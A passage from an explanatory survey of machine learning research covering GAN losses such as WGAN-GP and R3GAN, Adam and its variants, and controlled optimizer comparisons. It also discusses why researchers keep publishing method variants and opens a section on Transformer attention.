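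The c-transform WGAN approximates the Wasserstein distance more accurately than WGAN-GP does, at least between the small batches of images used in each training step. But it produced blurry faces, while those from WGAN-GP looked realistic. Stanczuk and colleagues traced this to the Wasserstein distance comparing images pixel by pixel. Sharp photographs of two different people differ in many pixels, while a blurred average face is moderately close to every face. In their measurements, a batch of identical average faces was closer to real faces than another batch of real faces was, so a perfect generator would do worse on this loss than one that always produced the average face.

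This is strong evidence that the Wasserstein theory does not explain the method's success. The evidence for their alternative explanation, that restricting the discriminator produced the benefit, is weaker. They showed that such a restriction also improved an ordinary GAN, but only on a simple two-dimensional problem, and otherwise relied on work by Fedus and colleagues and by Lucic and colleagues. Still, the incorrect explanation led to a useful component, the gradient penalty, which other GANs could use without the Wasserstein distance it was designed for.

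### R3GAN returns to the loss

Penalties of this kind lasted longer than most of the losses. StyleGAN, a leading series of image generators, combined the non-saturating loss with a penalty called $R_1$. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that the loss itself still needed changing. Their model, R3GAN, uses an idea that Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). If $C$ is the discriminator's raw score, the discriminator minimises

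$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(C(x) - C(\hat{x}))$$

and the generator minimises the same expression with $x$ and $\hat{x}$ swapped. Under the non-saturating loss, a generated image with a score of 4 already has a 98 percent probability of being real, so it provides little gradient. If it is paired with a real image that scores 6, the relativistic probability is only 12 percent, and the gradient remains strong.

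The pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. With the older loss, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between fake and real, even if they look alike. Comparing generated images with individual real ones keeps a boundary near each real image. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the relativistic loss has no local minima where modes collapse, but they also prove that gradient descent on it does not always converge.

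To remedy this, Huang and colleagues added $R_1$ and a second penalty, $R_2$, which push the discriminator's gradient towards zero on real and generated images respectively. The WGAN-GP penalty instead pushes the gradient's size towards 1, so the generator keeps changing even when it is already perfect. They proved that with either $R_1$ or $R_2$, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small enough.

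The theorem is of little use far from the solution, where real training starts. On a test designed to reveal mode collapse, with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, training with $R_1$ alone broke down. With both penalties, the older loss produced 693 of the kinds and the relativistic loss produced all 1,000.

On photographs of faces, the loss contributed less. Huang and colleagues removed the special features of StyleGAN2, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65 and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05, so the loss accounts for about 15 percent of the improvement. Huang and colleagues say that the new loss also made training stable enough for the modern network, but they made the changes in a fixed order, so these scores do not show how the older loss would have performed with that network.

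### Why the flow of losses stopped

In October 2019, *The Six Fronts of the Generative Adversarial Networks* still described GANs as the most studied generative models. By January 2023, *Multimodal Deep Learning* treated their long lead in generating images from text as over. Attention had moved to diffusion models. These train a single network with no second network opposing it, so the instability that motivated many GAN losses does not arise in the same form.

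Huang and colleagues give further reasons. GANs had a reputation for being hard to train, and many researchers believed they did not scale. The networks inside leading GANs still resembled a design from 2015, while diffusion researchers had adopted newer ones. Diffusion models also covered more of the variety in the data. Most of the field left GANs without settling which loss was best. No experiment separates the causes, but the controlled comparisons were probably not the main one, since GAN research kept growing after Lucic and colleagues published theirs.

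GANs keep a clear advantage in speed. R3GAN generates an image in a single pass, while the diffusion models that Huang and colleagues compared it with need tens or hundreds. When fully trained on the face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 4.98 for a diffusion model that used 200 passes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large-scale generation from text. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used the R3GAN recipe, with a relativistic loss and both penalties, as the GAN baseline in a comparison with diffusion and related models.

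## Optimizers from Adam to 2021

GANs and diffusion models use different losses, but training either requires an optimizer, and the most popular is Adam. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced it as a combination of two earlier methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) puts that paper's citations at nearly 250,000. The algorithm is only a few lines long, and researchers have published variants of almost every line.

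### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

Let $\theta_t$ be a parameter after step $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient at that step. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running sum $u_t$ of past gradients and moves the parameter against it:

$$u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta u_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$, often 0.9 or more, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Every parameter has the same learning rate, so one with gradients 100 times as large takes steps 100 times as large. Adam removes most of this difference by keeping two running averages for each parameter:

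$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The first average, $m_t$, tracks the gradient and acts as momentum. The second, $v_t$, tracks the squared gradient, so its square root measures how large the gradients have recently been. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old values fade from each average. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ correct for this. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested a learning rate of 0.001, decay rates of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.999 for its square, and a value of $10^{-8}$ for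 $\epsilon$.

In the one-parameter model $w \times x$, the first gradient was −16. Adam's averages become $m_1 = -1.6$ and $v_1 = 0.256$, and the corrections turn these into −16 and 256. Adam therefore raises $w$ by $0.001 \times 16/16 = 0.001$. A first gradient of −1,600 would have produced the same step. Later steps stay close to $\alpha$ while the gradients have the same sign. The steps shrink when the signs alternate, because $\hat m_t$ falls towards zero but $\hat v_t$ does not.

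AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, the pull of parameters towards zero. Software libraries commonly implemented the pull by adding a penalty to the loss ($L_2$ regularisation), which adds $\lambda\theta$ to each gradient. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as shrinking every parameter by a fixed proportion at each step, once $\lambda$ is rescaled. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of $\lambda$ makes the two equal under Adam, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else. Suppose two parameters both equal 1, their gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient, but after the division the pull on the first parameter is about 100 times weaker than on the second. AdamW takes the pull out of the gradient and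 applies it separately:

$$\theta_t = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments on two image data sets, separating weight decay from the gradient update lowered Adam's test error by a relative 15 percent. It also made the best weight decay setting depend less on the learning rate, so both are easier to tune.

### Four more edits to Adam

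Many other variants also come down to a single substitution. These four are typical (the NAdam entry leaves out the corrections for starting at zero):

| Variant | Part of Adam | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| NAdam | $m_t$ in the final step | $\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1) g_t$ |
| AMSGrad | $v_t$ in the final step | the largest $v$ so far |
| RAdam | $\alpha$ | $\alpha r_t$, where $r_t$ rises towards 1 |
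| AdaBelief | $g_t^2$ in the average $v_t$ | $(g_t - m_t)^2$ |

NAdam gives the newest gradient extra weight to imitate Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a form of momentum with better guarantees on some problems. In *Incorporating Nesterov Momentum into Adam*, Dozat (2016) supported it with one experiment, in which he trained a network to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits and tuned only the learning rate. NAdam reached a lower loss than the five other optimizers, including Adam, but Dozat described the evidence as preliminary.

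AMSGrad corrects an error in the theory behind Adam. Kingma and Ba had claimed to prove that, on convex problems, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameter value. Reddi, Kale and Kumar, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), found a mistake in the proof and gave counterexamples. In the simplest to follow, which Heilman and Mohanty also use, a parameter between −1 and 1 meets losses whose slopes repeat the pattern 2.1, −1, −1. The slopes add up to 0.1, so the best value is −1. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it takes one step left and two equal steps right and ends up at 1, the worst value. AMSGrad divides all three gradients by the largest size, 2.1, so it takes one full step left and two steps of 0.48 to the right, and slowly moves toward −1.

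Heilman and Mohanty proved that examples of this kind exist for every setting of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but they note that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad. Developers successfully trained the language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with settings in the range that the original counterexample covered, so the flaw seems to have little effect on ordinary training.

RAdam addresses Adam's first steps, when $v_t$ is based on few gradients and is unreliable. Practitioners already stabilized early training with warmup, which means starting with a low learning rate and raising it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, argued that warmup works by reducing this early variance, and derived a correction factor, $r_t$, to do the same. Under the formula for $r_t$ in *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), with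 $\beta_2 = 0.999$, RAdam skips the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ for the first four steps. The factor is then about 0.02 at step 5, 0.22 at step 100, 0.65 at step 1,000 and 0.98 at step 5,000. After that RAdam is almost exactly Adam, so its main effect is a built-in warmup. Later optimizers, including *NOVAK* (2026), still use the correction.

AdaBelief uses $m_t$ as a prediction of the next gradient and takes small steps when the prediction is poor. If every gradient is 1, Adam's step is $\alpha$, while AdaBelief's denominator shrinks towards zero and its steps grow. If the gradients jump randomly between 1 and −1, $m_t$ stays near zero and the two methods behave alike. *AdaBelief Optimizer* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reported that the method beat others on image classification and language modelling, and made GAN training more stable than a well-tuned Adam did.

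### Why a tuned Adam should never lose to momentum

Each of these papers compared its method with Adam, and many of the comparisons left $\epsilon$ at its default. That constant is what lets Adam imitate momentum, and Choi and colleagues based on it their argument that a fully tuned Adam can never do worse. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the denominator $\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon$ is practically the same for every parameter at every step, so dividing by it only rescales the learning rate. A larger $\alpha$ can undo the rescaling. With $\beta_1 = \gamma$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and

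$$\alpha_t = \epsilon\,\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}$$

Adam comes as close to momentum as one likes when $\epsilon$ grows. (Their appendix leaves $1-\gamma$ out of this learning rate but includes it in the resulting update.)

In the one-parameter model, momentum with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ took $w$ from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.68. Adam takes nearly the same steps if $\epsilon$ is 1,000,000 and $\alpha_1$ is 50,000. On the first step, $\hat m_1$ is −16 and the denominator is 1,000,016, so $w$ rises by 0.79999. On the second step, the gradient is −9.6, $\hat m_2$ is −11.73, $\alpha_2$ is 75,000 and the denominator is 1,000,009.6, so $w$ rises by 0.88 to 2.68. A wide enough search can find a learning rate of 50,000, though people would be unlikely to guess it.

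A similar calculation shows that NAdam contains Nesterov's method. The argument can't be used to rank Adam, NAdam and RMSProp, since none contains the others, and Choi and colleagues found no clear winner among the three. It also doesn't show whether anyone could find the right settings in practice.

To test that, Choi and colleagues revisited two published rankings. The first came from Wilson and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that Adam had worse test accuracy than gradient descent on every task they tried. They had tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result on one image network, using the same code and the same search. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and momentum, gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam all reached nearly identical test error. The second ranking came from DeepOBS, a set of standard test problems for optimizers. With only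 the learning rate tuned, Adam did worse than momentum on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), and gradient descent was slightly better than both at predicting the text of *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned every optimizer hyperparameter, Adam did best on both tasks, followed by momentum and then gradient descent.

The ranges they searched help explain these reversals. For the network that Wilson and colleagues had used, the final range for Adam's $\epsilon$ ran from a million to ten billion, so Adam probably caught up with momentum there by becoming nearly equivalent to it. On a small Transformer trained as a language model, the range was $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, and Adam needed only 60 percent as many steps as momentum to reach the target error. Across four tasks, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude.

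Choi and colleagues often found a good setting in fewer than 20 trials, but only after earlier experiments had narrowed the search ranges, and they say the effort that took is hard to quantify. A researcher starting a new task without that experience may well get worse results from Adam than from momentum.

### Fifteen optimizers on eight problems

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) studied that researcher's situation. They listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested fifteen popular ones, including momentum, Adam and all four variants in the table above. They used eight DeepOBS problems: an artificial function, two networks that learn to generate images, four image classifiers, and a network that predicts the next character in *War and Peace*.

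Schmidt and colleagues gave each optimizer four tuning budgets: a single run with default settings, and 25, 50 and 75 runs with randomly chosen settings. They also tried four schedules for changing the learning rate during training, which were a constant rate, a smooth decay, a decay with restarts, and a trapezoid in which the rate rises over the first tenth of training and falls over the last, for $15 \times 8 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}920$ configurations. They repeated the chosen setting in each configuration with ten seeds, bringing the total to 53,760 runs.

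These are some of the results with the largest budget and a constant learning rate, with the standard deviation over the seeds. The first column is a loss, so lower is better, and the others are percentages of correct answers:

| Optimizer | Generating digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *War and Peace* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 36.00 ± 11.09 | 83.16 ± 0.56 | 56.21 ± 0.67 | 61.97 ± 0.12 |
| Adam | 27.77 ± 0.03 | 82.95 ± 0.70 | 54.84 ± 0.65 | 61.97 ± 0.12 |
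| NAdam | 27.73 ± 0.09 | 83.58 ± 0.45 | 53.44 ± 1.27 | 62.01 ± 0.11 |
| AMSGrad | 27.85 ± 0.07 | 83.42 ± 0.65 | 52.34 ± 1.03 | 61.52 ± 0.13 |
| RAdam | 27.81 ± 0.06 | 82.85 ± 0.52 | 53.98 ± 1.00 | 61.98 ± 0.13 |
| AdaBelief | 28.01 ± 0.06 | 82.85 ± 0.59 | 53.76 ± 1.35 | 61.26 ± 0.17 |

None of the four variants consistently beats Adam, and all four have lower averages than Adam on CIFAR-100. Some gaps, such as AdaBelief's 0.7 points on *War and Peace*, are larger than the variation between seeds. But Schmidt and colleagues tuned each optimizer only once, with a single seed, so the spread in the table doesn't include variation from tuning. When they tuned two of the optimizers again, the results shifted enough to change rankings on individual problems.

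The learning-rate schedule often mattered more than the choice of variant. On CIFAR-100, the trapezoidal schedule raised Adam's accuracy from 54.8 to 58.5 percent. That gain was larger than the gap between Adam and any of the four variants at a constant rate. The schedule also affected how the variants compared with Adam. On the same dataset, AdaBelief beat Adam by 2.4 points with smooth decay and 50 tuning runs, but by 0.1 points with the trapezoidal schedule and 75 runs.

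Momentum beat Adam on CIFAR-100 under all three of these schedules, by as much as eight points. Schmidt and colleagues kept Adam's $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, which prevents Adam from approximating momentum, so this result does not refute the inclusion argument. Choi and colleagues had used the same network and data, searched values of $\epsilon$ from 100 to a million, and found Adam ahead. Schmidt and colleagues knew of the issue and suggested treating Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as a different optimizer.

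Schmidt and colleagues advised trying several optimizers at their default settings and keeping the best, which worked about as well as tuning one of them. On most problems, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound (a variant that limits Adam's step sizes) fell within the range of the tuned methods. The exceptions were the two image generators. Tuning helped, but with diminishing returns, and 50 runs improved on the defaults by a median of about 3.4 percent. They suspected that switching optimizers resembles switching schedules, because each optimizer changes its effective step size over time in its own way.

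They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that the field was "in danger of being drowned by noise". They asked for methods that differ more from existing ones, or that tune themselves during training.

### What nobody had tested by 2021

By 2021, Adam looked like a sound default, the learning rate and its schedule deserved most of the tuning, and few variants seemed to matter. Researchers also favored Adam over its variants. Schmidt and colleagues counted 119 mentions of Adam in the titles and abstracts of preprints from 2020, compared with 11 of AMSGrad, three of AdaBelief, one of RAdam and none of NAdam.

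But this evidence came from small networks. Schmidt and colleagues left out Transformers and large image data sets, and warned that their advice about default settings might not hold for Transformers or GANs. They also kept regularisation fixed and did not test AdamW, the variant of Adam later used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Choi and colleagues did train a Transformer, and the choice of optimizer made a clearer difference there than on any other task they describe. They used one batch size per task, although earlier work had found that larger batches widen the gaps between optimizers.

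Most importantly, neither study covered the pretraining of large language models, where a single run can be too expensive to repeat 75 times and cutting the number of steps by even 10 percent would be very valuable. Optimizers such as Muon and SOAP later targeted this setting. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers on language models of up to a billion parameters and found that the rankings changed with model size and text length.

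## Why researchers publish variants: explanations since 2016

Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were enough optimizers, but researchers kept publishing new ones. Some explanations are based on the rewards researchers get for new methods. Others don't depend on bad incentives. If enough people make small changes and the results are noisy, some changes will look like improvements. Researchers have measured a few of these causes, such as the growth in the number of authors. Others are only plausible, and it is unclear how many variants any one cause produces.

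### Credit for new methods

*The duplication crisis* (Taylor-King, 2024) describes many similar methods in single-cell biology, where researchers measure gene activity one cell at a time. The instruments sometimes miss an active gene, and imputation methods estimate the missing value. Nobody can check the estimate, because the gene may really have been inactive. Taylor-King estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of papers have nevertheless proposed such methods, each with its own code and a brief comparison with other methods.

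His explanation is that researchers get credit for publishing their own paper but not for improving someone else's. Suppose a student finds a small change that improves an existing tool. If she gives the changed tool a new name, she has a paper that other people can cite, whereas sending the change to the tool's developers would add a few lines to their code without making her an author of their paper.

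Taylor-King calls this a "working hypothesis". If it is right, people will combine their tools more often where promotion depends less on publications. He cites as evidence PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine learning libraries that came from companies and attracted more contributors over time, while academic tools went through waves of popularity. But he has no hard numbers, and companies can also pay teams to maintain their software, which would produce the same pattern. He also cites an online catalogue of over 1,800 single-cell tools. These tools do many different jobs, so the total does not show how many duplicate one another.

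Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted acronyms in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Acronyms in titles rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. About 88 percent of machine learning acronyms appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79 percent across science. These figures fit the credit hypothesis, but acronyms name data sets and standard techniques as well as new methods, and the counts do not show why authors chose them.

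### What reviewers reward

A new method also has to get through peer review. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) say they believe peer review "places a premium on technical novelty". An author who gets a better score by tuning an old method has learned something useful but has little to present as new. Adding a modification solves that problem, even if the tuning produced the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who retested several network designs for modelling language. They found that the published improvements came from better tuning, and that the LSTM, a design from 1997, beat its successors when all of them were tuned equally.

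Authors can also present several changes together without ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time to see which ones matter. Readers then assume that every change was necessary. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of the practice but knew that equations convinced reviewers.

Strong results may also help a flawed paper get accepted because conferences usually review papers in a single round. A reviewer who rejects the paper cannot be sure that anyone will fix it before the next conference, so accepting it may seem better. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that rapid growth has left the field with less experienced reviewers, who are more likely to demand new architectures. They label all of these causes as speculation.

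Evidence from peer review supports only part of this account. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. Acceptance correlated with clearer writing, earlier submission and, most strongly, a prompt and substantial exchange with the reviewers, though good papers may simply be easier to defend. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR review scores with a citation-based measure of how much each paper later disrupted its field, and found practically no correlation. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3 percent against 9.5). So reviewers do not seem to select the ideas that later change the field, but they could still be rewarding methods that look new.

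Evaluators also appear to dislike too much novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators, and the most novel proposals got lower scores. If conference reviewers behave the same way, a small change to a familiar method may be safer than either a radical idea or no new method at all.

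The randomness of peer review gives authors another reason to write several small papers. NeurIPS twice had two committees independently judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). If a quarter of papers were accepted purely at random, an author with four submissions would have a 68 percent chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 25 percent for an author with one. The real advantage is smaller because quality also matters, but the more review depends on luck, the less authors gain by spending a year on one ambitious paper.

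### Cheap changes and lucky winners

Small papers also take little work to produce. AdaBelief differs from Adam in one expression, and anyone can download the code for Adam and the data for a standard test. Finding out whether such a change helps in general takes far more work. Schmidt and colleagues needed tens of thousands of training runs to compare optimizers.

Shared code and benchmarks plausibly increase the number of variants, but there is little evidence for this. Pruning researchers published 81 papers without agreeing on a common benchmark, so a subfield can produce many variants without one. Shared code also makes controlled comparisons easier, which should help expose variants that do not work.

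It also matters that variants are easy to produce, because the more of them people try, the better the luckiest one will look. Suppose 20 teams each invent a variant, and every variant is exactly as good as the baseline, with a true score of 70. Each team trains its variant once, and the choice of seed shifts the score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 71.9. With 100 teams, it would score about 72.5.

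Now suppose each team also trains the baseline once and writes a paper only if its variant wins by more than a point. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so roughly five of the 20 teams will write a paper. Their average reported gain will be 1.8 points. Readers will see five apparent improvements but not the other 15 attempts.

A single author can produce the same gain through tuning. If she tries 20 settings of her new method, with the same spread of 1 point, and compares the best with one typical setting of the baseline, the new method wins by about 1.9 points. The baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning. This mistake can be harder to detect than a lucky seed, because a good setting may really be better and keep scoring near 71.9 in repeated runs, whereas a lucky run falls back to about 70 with new seeds. Averaging five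 seeds per method would cut the expected gain from lucky seeds to about 0.8 points, but it would not correct for unequal tuning.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, let companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one with the highest score. In simulations with up to 50 private versions, the expected best score kept rising with the number of versions. The evidence for published methods is less direct. Many gains in metric learning and recommendation shrank or disappeared when researchers tuned the older methods properly, as we would expect if the gains came from luck and unequal tuning. But a few newer methods, such as CosFace, kept leads too large to be chance, so luck and unequal tuning do not explain every gain.

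### How weak comparisons can spread without bad intent

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, used a simulation to show that careless methods can spread even if every researcher is honest. This can happen even though one might expect careful groups to expose the lucky winners and gain a better reputation.

Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which 10 percent are true. A lab can publish a test of a new hypothesis only if the result is positive. Each lab has a power $W$, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100. Careful work takes time, so the probability that a lab starts a new study in a given step is

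$$h = 1 - 0.2 \log_{10} e$$

Effort also lowers the false-positive rate, the probability that a test of a false hypothesis gives a positive result:

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}$$

With $W$ fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for a careful and a careless lab that test only new hypotheses:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per 100 steps | 62.5 | 100 |
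| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies with a positive result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Publications per 100 steps | 7.8 | 68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes nearly nine times as much. After each step, the program closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs, then draws another ten and copies the one that has earned the most credit from publications. The copy has the same effort as the original, apart from an occasional small random change. Labs with slightly lower effort publish more, so the program copies them more often. All labs started at an effort of 75. Over a million steps, the average fell to a very low level and false discoveries became common, even though no lab cheated or decided to cut corners.

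Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication could stop the decline. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the original lab's reward for the result. Effort fell more slowly but still collapsed, even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless labs escaped detection and published the most.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found that a coding error in the original program had prevented labs from acting on their own rate of replication. In the corrected version, nearly all studies became replications for a while, because replications were always publishable and labs could do them with little effort. Once effort had fallen far enough, new hypotheses became more rewarding and the labs returned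 to them. A separate model by Higginson and Munafò gives a similar result. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* summarises it as showing that research groups do best for themselves by mostly seeking new results with small studies that have only 10 to 40 percent power.

In machine learning, effort would include tuning the baseline and running enough random seeds. A group that skips this work finds more apparent improvements and finishes sooner, and its students learn to compare methods in the same way. This is plausible, but Smaldino and McElreath's evidence comes from other fields. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power from 1960 to 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 24 percent and did not improve over time, despite repeated warnings. This fits their model, but the expense of large studies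 could also explain it.

In the model, a lab also gets only a small bonus when others confirm its result. In machine learning, a widely adopted method such as Adam can earn its inventors far more credit than a dozen ignored variants, which gives researchers a reason to look for methods that work.

### More authors and arXiv's cap

Even if researchers' habits stayed the same, a larger field would publish more variants. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the growth in computer science papers came from more authors and how much from more papers per author. When they divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9 percent of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025 on arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review). When they credited each paper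 to its first author alone, the figure was 91.1 percent.

Average output per author stayed stable even though authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised theirs by 41 percent, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. About two thirds of the authors in 2025 had joined arXiv's computer science section since 2021, and these newcomers, with only 0.33 papers each on average, held the overall figure down.

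Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, seem to contradict this result. They found that the number of AI papers per faculty member had doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 a year. But they divided the papers by the number of faculty members, not counting students, so a professor who takes on more students looks more productive even if each person in the group writes no more than before.

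Li and colleagues found that AI subfields accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in computer science papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. This is good evidence on the number of papers, but they did not separate variants from other work. An increase in the number of authors can explain why there are more variants, but not why researchers choose to write variants rather than something else.

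AI tools are now adding to the growth in papers by making them faster to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions across all fields in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a "stopgap" while it develops new standards and improves moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

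One month of data is too little to estimate how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap, but the cap probably affects few people. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. The average computer science author appeared on about 2.4 papers a year in 2023–2025, far below the 24 that the cap allows.

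### How authors and reviewers may adapt to each other

More submissions could also change how people review, which would in turn change what authors write. Liu and colleagues describe this as a game. Authors choose between exploratory research and research that they design to get accepted. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and judging it quickly by superficial signs of quality. Let $x$ be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and $y$ the share of reviews that are quick. The extra payoff from aiming for acceptance, compared with exploring, is

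$$a + by$$

and the extra payoff from a quick review, compared with a careful one, is

$$c + dx$$

If $b$ is positive, quick reviews make acceptance-oriented work more attractive. If $d$ is positive, acceptance-oriented work makes quick reviews more attractive, for example because such work takes little effort to produce and adds to reviewers' workload. People gradually switch to whichever option benefits them more.

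Suppose $a = -2$, $b = 5$, $c = -3$ and $d = 5$. Aiming for acceptance then has a positive extra payoff if more than 40 percent of reviews are quick, and quick reviewing has one if more than 60 percent of authors aim for acceptance. If a community starts with 30 percent of authors aiming for acceptance and 20 percent of reviews quick, both extra payoffs are negative and both practices die out. If it starts with 80 and 70 percent under the same rules, both extra payoffs are positive and both practices take over. When only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on which group adapts faster.

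Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning, not a forecast. They too used illustrative values, so nobody knows whether a real conference has the two stable outcomes or, if it does, which side of the boundary it is on. The model also does not separate variants from other acceptance-oriented work. Growth in the number of authors could weaken the feedback, because new authors are potential reviewers, as Li and colleagues point out. If the number of reviewers keeps pace with the number of papers, each reviewer's workload need not rise.

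### Learning, rediscovery and real differences

Some variants would appear even with ideal incentives, because changing one part of a working method is a manageable project that teaches a student how the code and experiments work. Taylor-King similarly says that he spent his PhD on mathematical models few people needed, but learned valuable techniques from the work. It is unclear how many variants are student exercises. About three quarters of newcomers to arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so most were not beginners.

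Researchers can also find the same idea independently. If the number of people working on a method doubles, the number of pairs who might make the same discovery roughly quadruples. Kunc and Kléma's catalogue of activation functions includes clear cases of reinvention, although it does not show whether the later inventors knew of the earlier work.

Publishing quickly may even be a good way to find better methods. Some readers of a draft by Lipton and Steinhardt compared quick publication to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples and usually learns faster than a method that computes every gradient exactly. A 2012 paper that brought a breakthrough in image classification combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but running the ablations first might not have been worth the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt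 accept this for exceptional results, but reply that better experiments often take only a few extra days.

Finally, a variant that is no better on average may be the best choice for a particular application, as WGAN-GP seemed to be for generating faces. Taylor-King complains that reviews of single-cell methods never reach a definitive answer and only recommend different methods for different experiments. Such recommendations are useful to people running those experiments, provided the differences are real. But different methods can also win on different tasks by chance. If 20 equally good methods compete on five unrelated tasks, there is a 58 percent chance that each task will have a different winner. To tell whether a method suits a task, researchers have to repeat the comparison on that task with new random seeds and equal tuning.

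## Transformer and attention variants, 2017 to 2026

Since Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017, researchers have published modifications of almost every part of it. Many change one component in the hope of better scores, but controlled comparisons have found little benefit from most of these changes. Others replace softmax attention, whose computation grows quickly with text length, so that models can process long documents more efficiently. These replacements do differ from softmax attention in their ability to recall earlier text, which is important.

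### Softmax attention and its cost

A Transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention layer computes three new vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of all tokens up to $t$, and outputs a weighted average of their values:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(k_j^\top q_t / \sqrt{d})}\, v_i$$

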